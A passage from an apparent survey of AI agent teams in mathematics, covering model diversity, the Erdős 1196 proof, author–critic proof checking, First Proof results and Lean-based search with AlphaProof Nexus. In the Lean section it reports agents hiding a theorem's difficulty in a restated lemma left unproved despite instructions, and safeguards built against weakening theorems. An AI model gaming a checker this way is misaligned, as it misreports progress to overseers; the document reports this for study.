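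The theorem assumes an ideal reader that works out everything its text implies. No agent is close to that in mathematics, where a short statement may imply an answer that nobody can derive. Messages between copies can therefore still help by sharing the results of long computations, and roles can help by leading copies to try different computations.

There is some evidence that giving agents different scientific backgrounds helps. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes 16 simulated researchers, all running the same model, that searched for better designs for a component of language models. The team last improved on its best design at iteration 68 when the researchers' prompts gave them different backgrounds, and at iteration 22 when they didn't. But this compares only one run of each kind, and two runs of the same system could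 differ as much by chance.

In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), only teams with two complementary roles recovered a complete formula from the physics of water waves. These teams also had larger budgets than the single agents, so the researchers do not attribute their success to coordination. Communication can help even without roles, as it did for the agents that Park and colleagues tested.

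There is also little evidence on whether giving agents different material to read helps. In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration in Multi-Agent Systems for Content Inference*, Yamamoto, Iida and colleagues (2025) gave copies of GPT-4o-mini access to databases of papers from different fields. The agents had to guess a paper's abstract from its title, and each test paper drew on at least two fields. The best team averaged 0.588 on a measure of similarity to the real abstract, compared with 0.535 for a single agent with access to every field and 0.552 for one with access to only the relevant fields. However, the teams used more computation, and the measure may depend more on matching vocabulary than on matching ideas. Adding specialists from less relevant fields lowered the score in three of the four team structures.

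Agents that hold different evidence also have to share it and use it well. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents that each held part of the evidence debated questions with four possible answers. The debating agents did better than independent agents that had a smaller budget, but worse than random guessing.

### Erdős problem 1196

A single agent can also combine ideas from different fields, as GPT-5.4 Pro did in April 2026 to solve Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members, about 0.16 for this example. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier bound, by the mathematician Jared Lichtman, was about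 1.399.

The proof uses chains, such as 1, 2, 4, 12, in which each number divides the next. A primitive set contains at most one number from any chain. Suppose a random procedure generates chains, and let h(n) be the probability that a chain passes through n. For any primitive set A,

Σ h(n) ≤ 1, summing over the members n of A

To prove the conjecture, it is enough to find a procedure for which h(n) is very close to 1/(n log n) when n is large.

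*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, explains that much of the earlier work implicitly used a procedure that repeatedly divides a number by its largest prime factor. From 12, it always goes to 4, then 2, then 1. This procedure favours numbers whose largest prime factor is small, so the simplest version of the argument gives a bound of only about 1.78.

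GPT-5.4 Pro's proof instead chooses the divisor at random. It goes from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. Number theorists call Λ the von Mangoldt function. The probabilities add up to 1 because of a standard identity:

Σ Λ(q) = log n, summing over the divisors q of n

From 12, for example, the chain goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. This removes the bias. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score is at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x.

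In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Tao says everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. They had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model used a formula well known in related areas, but nobody had applied it to this kind of question.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave the model a single prompt, and it found the solution in about 80 minutes without a team.

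The result was also repeatable. In the discussion below Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao summarizes ten more runs of the same model, which the company Arb Research had asked not to search the internet. Eight produced apparent proofs, most in about an hour. If each run has an 80% chance of success, at least one of two independent runs will succeed 96% of the time, so communication between agents could raise the success rate only slightly.

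The runs also show that copies of a model can approach a problem in very similar ways. Almost all of them built a random chain, although none emphasised the von Mangoldt procedure. This approach happened to work here, but it might not have worked on another problem.

Nobody knows how often a single agent can do this. Tao points out in the discussion that people have run models thousands of times on Erdős problems and mostly report the successes.

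### Why different models might help

Models with different training may fail on different problems. If two models each fail with probability f, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = f² + ρ · f · (1 − f)

Suppose two models each solve 10% of a set of problems, so each fails on a fraction f = 0.9. If their failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), at least one of them solves 19% of the problems. With ρ = 0.5 the figure is 14.5%, and with ρ = 1 it is 10%. Any gain over a single model requires no communication, so a fair test of a mixed team should compare it with the same mix of models working independently.

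*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) notes that people usually follow a rule of thumb and combine models from different families. It instead measures how often models fail on different questions and how much their answers differ. In tests with 11 models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks, accounting for these measures consistently improved results.

Mixing models can also improve results beyond what varied prompts achieve. On a logic benchmark in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a team of different models beat a team of the same size that used only the best single model, even when the single-model agents had varied prompts.

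### Choosing a model during the search

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a 2025 method, Multi-LLM AB-MCTS, that lets models build on each other's attempts. Sakana AI tested it on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. The models write the rule as a program, and the score is the number of examples the program gets right.

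The attempts form a tree that starts from the original puzzle. At each step, the search makes up to three choices:

1. It can go wider, by asking for a new solution from the current point in the tree, or deeper, by moving to an existing attempt.
2. If it goes deeper, it faces the same choice again at that attempt.
3. Once it decides to generate something new, it picks a model, which writes a program. The program's score then guides later choices.

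The search makes these choices by Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the score that option might produce. It draws one random value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest value. The highest value usually comes from an option with good past scores, but it sometimes comes from one with few trials, because that option's distribution is wide. The search therefore uses all the models early on and later concentrates on those that do well on the current puzzle.

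With 250 model calls per puzzle, repeated sampling from OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles. AB-MCTS with o4-mini alone raised this to 27.5%, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised it to just over 30%. Adding the two models solved only about four more puzzles, and the runs may not have cost the same even though they used the same number of calls. These scores count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. When the system had to submit two answers, it solved 19.2%. All three models are now far behind the best available.

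The result on one puzzle is close to what the hypothesis about combining ideas predicts. No single model solved it, but DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct answer by using a wrong attempt from o4-mini as a hint. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), the paper on the underlying search method, acknowledges that the method needs a reliable way to score attempts. The method therefore suits searches for constructions better than searches for proofs.

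### Mixed teams in debates and at equal cost

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) re-tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they rarely beat a single agent. The paper recommends mixing models. It tested this with four of the methods, choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random to produce each answer.

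| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed | Mixed minus the better single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thoughts | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixed teams gain 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two single-model teams. Someone who already knows which model is better should instead compare the mixed team with that model's team, and then the benefit is small or even negative.

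The mix gained mainly on questions that one of the two models could already answer, and it rarely succeeded where both had failed. Its benchmark gains may therefore not carry over to open research problems that every available model has failed to solve.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng et al., 2026) compared mixed and single-model teams at equal cost. One model planned each task and another carried it out. To see how the study matched costs, suppose a team using only a cheap model costs $1 per task and scores 40%, while a team using only an expensive model costs $3 and scores 60%. Sending half the tasks to each team would cost $2 per task on average and score 50%. So a mixed team that costs $2 per task must score more than 50% to be worthwhile.

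On coding tasks, the best of the 12 mixed pairings beat this baseline by 44 points and the worst fell 36 points short. In the best pairing, GPT-5.4 planned and the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 carried out the plan. With the roles reversed, the same two models fell 8.1 points short of the baseline. The largest gain on olympiad mathematics was 16.7 points, and mixing models made almost no difference on financial questions. Luck probably inflates the largest gains somewhat, since each is the best of many pairings. These gains also come from giving each model the job it does best rather than from combining ideas.

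All these tasks have known answers. Nobody appears to have compared teams of different models with teams of identical models at equal cost on open problems. The Station mixed model families but did not test the effect. Balko and colleagues let users choose a different model for each proving agent in Bolzano. They write that this "seems to" produce a wider variety of approaches, but they did not measure the variety.

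Mixing different agents can't help if they become alike. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), one model improved two separate populations of programs for packing circles into a square. Frequent exchange between the populations made them alike, while complete isolation kept them diverse but gave poor final results. A mixed team may face the same trade-off.

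### New ideas and new combinations

One way to tell a new idea from a new combination is to list a proof's ingredients and look for each in earlier work. For problem 1196, the identity for Λ is standard number theory. The argument that a random chain meets a primitive set at most once goes back to combinatorics of the 1960s, and the procedure based on the largest prime factor was implicit in a 1935 paper by Erdős. Building the chain from Λ was new, so the proof combined known ideas in a new way. A proof with a new idea in the stronger sense would have an ingredient found in no earlier work, such as a new kind of mathematical object.

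The result of this test depends on how finely one divides the proof, since most new concepts can be broken down into older ones. Hindsight also makes the test harder to apply. In his blog post, Tao calls the technique "very natural" in retrospect, yet specialists had missed it for decades.

A record of how the model found the combination might help, but the von Mangoldt function does not appear in the published summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's reasoning. In the discussion on Bloom's page, one mathematician suspected that luck had played a part. After the ten further runs, another commenter argued that so many workable variations were a sign of a real discovery.

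Mathematicians also disagree because they value different things. Those who care mainly about where the techniques came from may see a clever use of textbook material, while those who care about consequences will be more impressed, because Alexeev and colleagues used the method to settle further conjectures and give a short proof of a theorem from Lichtman's doctoral thesis. Tao told Scientific American that "the jury is still out" on the method's long-term significance.

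Feng and colleagues, who built Aletheia, proposed a scale that grades AI results by autonomy and by significance, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. Balko and colleagues used it to rate six of Bolzano's eight results as publishable research and two as minor. The scale does not distinguish new ideas from new combinations of existing ones, so a combination that transforms a field could rank above an original concept that leads nowhere.

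## Critic agents that review proofs written in ordinary language

Proof-checking software cannot check a proof in ordinary mathematical prose until someone translates it into a language such as Lean, so many teams rely on critic agents to find mistakes.

### The author–critic loop

An author agent drafts a proof, a critic agent lists its gaps and errors, and the author revises it. They repeat this until the critic accepts the proof or the budget runs out. In more careful designs, a second critic that has not seen the exchange makes the final decision.

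*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the author and critic agents both run GPT-5.5 Pro. The author keeps the proof in one file and its failed attempts and partial results in another. It can ask a coding agent to run a computation, or put a question to a "council" of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro), which answer independently. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, so it can check whether the author has dealt with its objections, but the system wipes this memory every three rounds. If a critic with a memory of earlier rounds accepts a proof, a critic without one must accept it too.

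The critic's memory is reset because a critic that has discussed an approach for several rounds tends to adopt the author's framing. It may then check only whether the author answered its last complaint, not whether the theorem follows. On one problem about operator algebras, the critic with a memory accepted the proof in seven different rounds. A fresh critic rejected it every time, and human referees later found serious gaps.

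A reset doesn't remove blind spots that come from the model itself. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker couldn't see the reasoning behind the proof, but it still often missed subtle flaws. On a problem about matroids, ProofCouncil's critic similarly accepted a proof that relied on a claim missing from the cited papers. When Schmitt and colleagues later showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, the model partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised how serious the gap was only after reading the human solution.

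### The First Proof tests

ProofCouncil took on both of those problems in First Proof, the series of tests on unpublished research problems. For the informal first batch, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted while anyone could try to solve them. Harvard FAS reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it could be hard to tell how much people had helped. According to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, the company had ChatGPT check its model's proofs in a back-and-forth, and for some problems its staff chose the best of a few attempts. The first batch therefore can't show how much the checking helped.

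The rules for the second batch were much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours for ten problems, with no human help, and could use only publicly available models. About 30 mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that any mathematical fix was too routine to need review.

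| System | Main model | Problems passed | Number passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

OpenAI's entry was just ChatGPT, given a single prompt for a complete and rigorous proof. It passed the same five problems as the UCLA system, which cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed six, although repeated errors on OpenAI's servers kept it from submitting anything for problem 6. The other two systems that used GPT-5.5 Pro both received flawless verdicts on that problem, so ProofCouncil would probably have solved it too. On the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, it passed six and ChatGPT passed four. Some verdicts were close, and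 *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives ProofCouncil six or seven and ChatGPT four or five. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.

Problem 3 suggests that systems with the same model can miss the same errors. In this problem, each coin lands heads with probability p, and the coins carry weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. ChatGPT based its answer on two lemmas that its cited sources did not contain. The UCLA system spent $637 on the problem instead of $16 and relied on two very similar lemmas, which its citations also did not support. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas.

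In the third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems with one prompt per problem, for $36 in total. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil now used Astra too, along with a Pro version of Astra and models from Anthropic and Google, so the critic was not the only difference. *MerLean*, another system, which ran on Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed only four. Adding agents and steps to a strong model can evidently make its results worse.

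ProofCouncil also did better on citations, which referees found adequate in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of ten for Astra alone.

The third batch also penalised wrong answers. A solution could score from −1 to 1 for correctness, and a blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit a proof only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A critic that can judge this is useful even if it never improves a proof. Jiang and colleagues note that Anthropic's entry, Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems. Three of its five submitted proofs passed. The fifth system, Humanize, used the open-weight model Kimi K3 and had no proofs pass.

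Both the problems and the scoring changed between the two batches, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is only a rough measure of its progress. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the batches into one success rate for the same reason.

### Open problems from working mathematicians

Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, at about $213 each. The researchers who had contributed the problems sent back 21 reviews:

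| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | 5 |
| Promising, with checks still under way | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem than the one intended | 2 |

No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve a problem. That is a good record, but the team changed its prompts between runs in response to feedback, so the figures don't measure the performance of one fixed system.

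The two misread problems point to another weakness of critics. A critic works from the same problem statement as the author, so it is likely to misread it in the same way. Only someone who knows the intended meaning can notice the mistake. Google DeepMind's Aletheia made this kind of mistake on a larger scale. Most of its correct answers to Erdős problems addressed questions that Erdős had not intended.

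ProofCouncil also made progress on Erdős problem 539. Take n different positive whole numbers and divide each one by the greatest common divisor it shares with each number in the set. How few different results can there be? The published bounds were of order n^(1/2) and n^(2/3). ProofCouncil found sets with at most

n^(1/2) · e^(C√(log n))

results, where C is a constant. The second factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, so the right exponent is 1/2. Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had announced years earlier that 2/3 was too high, but they apparently never published a proof.

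The author–critic loop can still plateau, as single agents do. When Schmitt and colleagues had a model review the logs, it found that ProofCouncil often spent many rounds trying to repair the same gap. A critic may even encourage this by listing faults in a proof, which leads the author to repair that proof instead of looking for another. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several author–critic pairs in parallel, which would cost considerably more.

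### QED's two-stage check

QED is designed to prevent this by separating the plan from the proof. One agent breaks the problem into precise intermediate claims, and another writes the proof. If the proof fails, a third agent decides whether to repair it, change the plan or start again with a different approach.

The checking has two stages because An and colleagues found that a single verifier with too many jobs missed critical errors. A structural verifier first compares the theorem word by word with the original problem, looks up every citation to confirm that the source contains the result, and checks that the parts of the argument form a complete proof. A second verifier checks the proof line by line only if it passes the first stage.

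QED also makes the author mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full. Models often explain easy steps at length and then write "clearly" where the difficulty begins. The First Proof referees complained of the same habit.

Seven experts or groups of experts gave QED 18 open research projects, and it solved five without human guidance. The experts considered three of the five results comparable to work in established specialist journals. The successful runs cost about $50 to $1,000 per project. Many of the 13 failures were on longstanding problems that specialists regard as very hard.

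QED can also have several models write proofs in parallel and then select the best one. But in all five successes the same model wrote and checked the proof, so they are not evidence that mixing models helps. They do suggest that a model can check its own proofs fairly well if it has specific things to check.

With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED checked 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. Experts later agreed with all 17. This is encouraging, but even if 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, 17 in a row would be correct about one time in twenty. The 17 also came from only a few projects, so they are not really independent. An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

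### What a critic adds to extra attempts

Neither ProofCouncil nor QED has been compared with the bare model at equal cost, which would be the most useful test. ProofCouncil spent about $350 per problem in the second First Proof batch, while one query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. The same money would have bought about 29 independent attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro at each problem.

An and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro five attempts at each of two probability problems that QED had solved, and all ten attempts left out essential steps. But at First Proof's price, five attempts cost about $60, while QED spent roughly $1,000 on one problem and $200 on the other. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail 59% of the time, but the 83 attempts that $1,000 buys would almost certainly include a correct proof.

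Someone would still have to find that proof among the other 82. A critic can do this filtering without sending comments to an author. For the same total cost, a fair test therefore compares an author–critic loop with a set of independent attempts and the same critic choosing among them. Any remaining advantage of the loop would come from the feedback.

On the coin problem, ProofCouncil's critic rejected every version of the solution, so a strict filter would have discarded one that the referees passed. This hints that feedback, or something else in the loop, matters. The critic may have applied too high a standard, since the problem was to find every suitable p and even the mathematicians who posed it had only a partial answer. Two members of the council also contributed useful ideas, so the result was not due to the critic alone.

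QED's developers also tested the system with parts removed. Without the separate planning step, it solved neither of the two probability problems, because the author agent kept switching strategies. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. These tests show which failures each part can prevent, but two problems are too few to measure how much each part raises the success rate.

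Even the "bare" model may contain a critic. Howlett describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in a framework that outsiders can't inspect, and says companies use other models to check the main model's work. If so, First Proof compared a system that had two layers of checking to one that had a single layer.

### Screening thousands of candidates

A critic's error rate matters more as the share of correct proofs falls. Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, s the chance that the critic accepts a correct proof, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

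c · s / (c · s + (1 − c) · a)

Suppose a team produces 10,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are correct, and its critic accepts 80% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 80 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so only 14% of the accepted proofs are correct. The critic rejects the other 9,425 candidates, which greatly reduces the reading, but experts must still read 575 proofs to find the 80 correct ones.

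A second critic with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 64 correct proofs and about 25 wrong ones, so 72% of the accepted proofs would be right. But if 200 of the wrong proofs contain mistakes that every copy of the model misses, the second critic would leave about 209 wrong proofs, and only 23% of the accepted proofs would be right. More copies of the critic would keep rejecting correct proofs without removing those 200.

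Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems shows that a verifier can accept many wrong answers. People graded 200 of the answers it accepted and found 137 wrong. The other 63 were correct, so at most 637 problems had no correct answer, and the verifier accepted a wrong answer to more than a fifth of those. QED's much better record may be due partly to a newer model and different problems.

A loop creates another risk, because the author keeps revising until the critic is satisfied. If the critic has a 5% chance of accepting a wrong proof in each round, it will accept one within 20 rounds with probability

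1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If an independent fresh critic must also agree, the chance per round falls to 0.25% and the total to about 5%. ProofCouncil allowed up to 200 rounds in its last set of trial runs, which would raise the total to 39%. The real figures will differ because successive drafts resemble one another, but a long loop needs a stricter final check than a short one.

A team also has to record its critics' decisions correctly. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof search with three critics that ran on different models. In one round, the Gemini and GPT critics found real errors in a proof, but a technical fault prevented the Claude critic from reviewing it. The system recorded the fault as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. This proof was wrong anyway, but the same fault could count against a correct one. The system needs to record "no review" separately from "accept" and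 "reject".

Measuring a critic's error rates requires proofs that experts have graded, and few exist. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from the second First Proof batch. It excludes the weakest system's solutions and any on which the referees disagreed, leaving 16 of 39. Only three of these are correct, far too few to estimate how often a critic rejects correct proofs.

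## Formal verification with a proof checker

A proof checker is far more reliable than critic agents, which sometimes accept wrong proofs. The most widely used one is Lean, which dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand. OpenAI and its rivals Buckmaster and Alpöge both used Lean for their September results on fluid equations, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

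### What Lean checks

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A proof consists of commands called tactics that each perform a small step, such as splitting a claim into cases. Lean tracks the remaining goals, and the proof is complete when none are left. The command `sorry` closes any goal without proving it. Agents use it as a placeholder, so a file can compile while parts of the proof are still missing.

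Once every `sorry` is gone, Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. It can't tell whether the theorem says what its author meant. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. An agent might write it like this:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
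```

In words, for every N there are two different primes p and q above N, and q − p is at most 2. The author meant q to be the larger prime, but the statement doesn't require that. Given any two different primes above N, we can call the larger one p. Then q − p is at most 2, and the "conjecture" follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept this proof. Replacing the last two conditions with q = p + 2 fixes the statement.

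Mistakes like this, called misformalisations, also happen in practice. In a 2025 thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone announced a Lean project with a theorem named RH, for the Riemann hypothesis. It compiled with no `sorry` and no new axioms. The hypothesis was still open, so the theorem must have stated something else.

Sometimes the original wording of a problem is at fault. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that solved two Erdős problems about the density of a set, which is the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to the set, as N grows. That share may never settle on one value, but the first Lean versions used a kind of density that requires it to settle. After the system found proofs, people amended the problems to refer to the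 lowest and highest levels that the share keeps returning to, and the system solved those versions too.

Agents that translate theorems into Lean often make such mistakes. Turing Agent, the system from Chen and colleagues that checks whether the pieces of a proof fit together, translated 143 theorems from computer science papers. Depending on the model, 97% or 99% of the translations compiled, but only 57% or 62% kept the original meaning. The latter two figures are approximate because another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the meaning.

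One partial safeguard is to make an agent prove easy facts about a definition before using it. When AlphaProof Nexus worked on number sequences, it first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first terms. This check catches many wrong definitions, but it doesn't catch a wrong conjecture about a correctly defined sequence.

### Reusing results without trust

In Danus, a language model reviews the facts that agents share, so mistakes can still spread. A lemma that Lean has accepted carries almost no such risk. Any agent can build on it without reading its proof or knowing which agent wrote it. The fullest version of AlphaProof Nexus stores every intermediate goal its agents have sent for proof, along with the result, and searches this store before it starts work on a new goal.

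People don't have to read the intermediate lemmas either, only the final statement and the definitions it uses. An agent that misstates a lemma may waste its time, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemma as written. In the first Fermat project at Anthropic, people wrote a single line of Lean, which stated the goal, and agents wrote, checked and proved the other statements.

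Lean's error messages also guide the next attempt. They show which line failed and what remains to prove there, whereas a critic may object only that a step is unclear.

The drawback is that Lean doesn't measure partial progress, and a proof with one gap may be no closer to completion than a proof with fifty. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the most promising failed attempts and found that agents often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. Agents still did this when explicitly told not to. Other attempts relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Neither fault can remain in a finished proof, but a team still depends on a language model's opinion to choose which unfinished proof to continue.

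### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus was the first large test of agents that search for new proofs of open problems directly in Lean. The user supplies a file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers show which parts the agents may edit, so they can't make the theorem easier. A separate program checks the result for tricks such as an added axiom that assumes the answer.

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared four designs that differ in whether the agents share their work and whether they can call AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad problems in Lean.

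| Design | Agents share work | Agents can call AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | no | no |
| B | no | yes |
| C | yes | no |
| D (full) | yes | yes |

In design A, each agent runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop. The model edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any errors go back to the model. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the agent writes what it has learned into the file as a comment and starts a new session from there. The agents never see each other's files, and all stop when one succeeds.

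Design B lets an agent send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the agent's plan depends on a false claim.

In C and D, the agents put their unfinished proofs into a common database and draw from it. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly ranks seven of these proofs at a time, and the rankings give each proof a rating like a chess player's. An agent looking for a proof to continue takes the one among the 64 best with the highest value of

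q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

where q is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is how often agents have already picked that proof, and V is the total number of picks. When V is 100, a proof that nobody has picked gets a bonus of 2, and one with nine picks gets 0.2. Untried proofs therefore come first, and later the ratings matter more.

The full design attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by early February 2026. It solved nine, which come from seven numbered problems because problems 12 and 741 each account for two. Two of the nine are variants of the main question. Experts confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original.

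Problem 12 dates from 1970 and has three questions. The system answered the first two, and the third is still open. The first question is whether there is an infinite set in which no member a divides the sum of two larger members b and c, but which still has at least a constant times √N members up to N. The agents built such a set from widely separated blocks and gave each block its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of that block's prime, and every number in later blocks leaves remainder 1 when divided by it. If b or c lies in a later block than a, then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime for a's block, so a cannot divide it. If all three lie in one block, they are so close together that b + c is less than 3a, so a could divide the sum only if b + c = 2a, which is impossible because b and c are both larger than a.

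To rule out that last case, the published proof constructs each block so that no three of its numbers are equally spaced. This is unnecessary, because b and c are both larger than a, so their sum must be more than 2a. Lean accepts correct proofs even if they contain unnecessary steps. Tsoukalas and colleagues also acknowledge that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both questions, which emerged after they shared the result.

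The system also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had picked as interesting but not famous and translated into Lean. The system proved 44 (9%) that people then confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproved. Newer agents do better, settling about a third of a different selection in the later *OEIS Open* tests.

In optimisation, the agents searched for an algorithm's settings and a proof about them at the same time. The user had marked the step-size schedule as editable. The agents found a new schedule and proved that with it the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, which is faster than the earlier guarantee.

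### Independent agents against the full design

After the survey, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four designs on the nine solved problems. For A and B, they ran 100 separate agents on each problem and divided them into groups of ten. A group succeeded if any member solved the problem. For C and D, they ran ten teams of ten. The comparison is therefore between ten separate agents (best@10) and a team of ten (team@10).

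| Erdős problem | A: independent | B: independent, with AlphaProof | C: sharing | D: sharing, with AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
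| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The basic agents solved each of the nine problems at least once. Adding up each column gives an expected 7.9 problems solved by ten independent basic agents and 7.2 by a full team of ten.

A and C differ only in whether the agents share work, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of communication. C did not beat A on any problem. With AlphaProof available, sharing raised the success rate on problem 125 from 20% to 50%, but lowered it on four others. With only ten trials per problem, D would lead A by as much as it did on problem 125 about 7% of the time even if the two were equally good. Under the same assumption, A's lead on problem 152 would arise only about 0.3% of the time, which makes it much harder to attribute to luck.

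Costs also varied by problem. On Problems 125 and 138, the full design cost one-fifth to one-half as much per proof as the designs without sharing. On 12(i), 12(ii), 152 and 26, it cost roughly twice as much. Problem 741(ii) was so easy that every design solved it for less than about $25. These figures exclude AlphaProof's cost of about $60 per problem, but including it would not change the ranking by more than the margin of error.

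The averages also count only successful attempts. Including the failures would make the full design look even better on problem 125, where it succeeded five times as often as the basic agents, but much worse on problem 152.

Problem 125 is the study's strongest evidence for using a team. If just one of the 100 basic agents solved it, it would take about 69 independent agents to match the 50% success rate of a full team of ten. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the full design keeps an advantage on the hardest problems for now, but may lose it as models improve. However, Problem 152 was also hard for every design, and independent agents did far better on it than the full team.

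The comparison favours the full design because it covers only problems that design had already solved. Nobody ran the basic agents on the other 344 problems, so the basic agents might have solved some that the full design missed. The full design solved problem 152 in the original survey but in only one of ten later attempts, so it probably missed other problems of similar difficulty by bad luck.

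The choice of model mattered more than any of this. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models, 100 basic agents solved none of the nine problems in 24 hours. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

The price of a few hundred dollars per problem understates the cost of a solution, because a team that doesn't know in advance which problems it can solve has to pay for the failed attempts too. At $300 each, 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem.

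### Systems that combine prose and Lean

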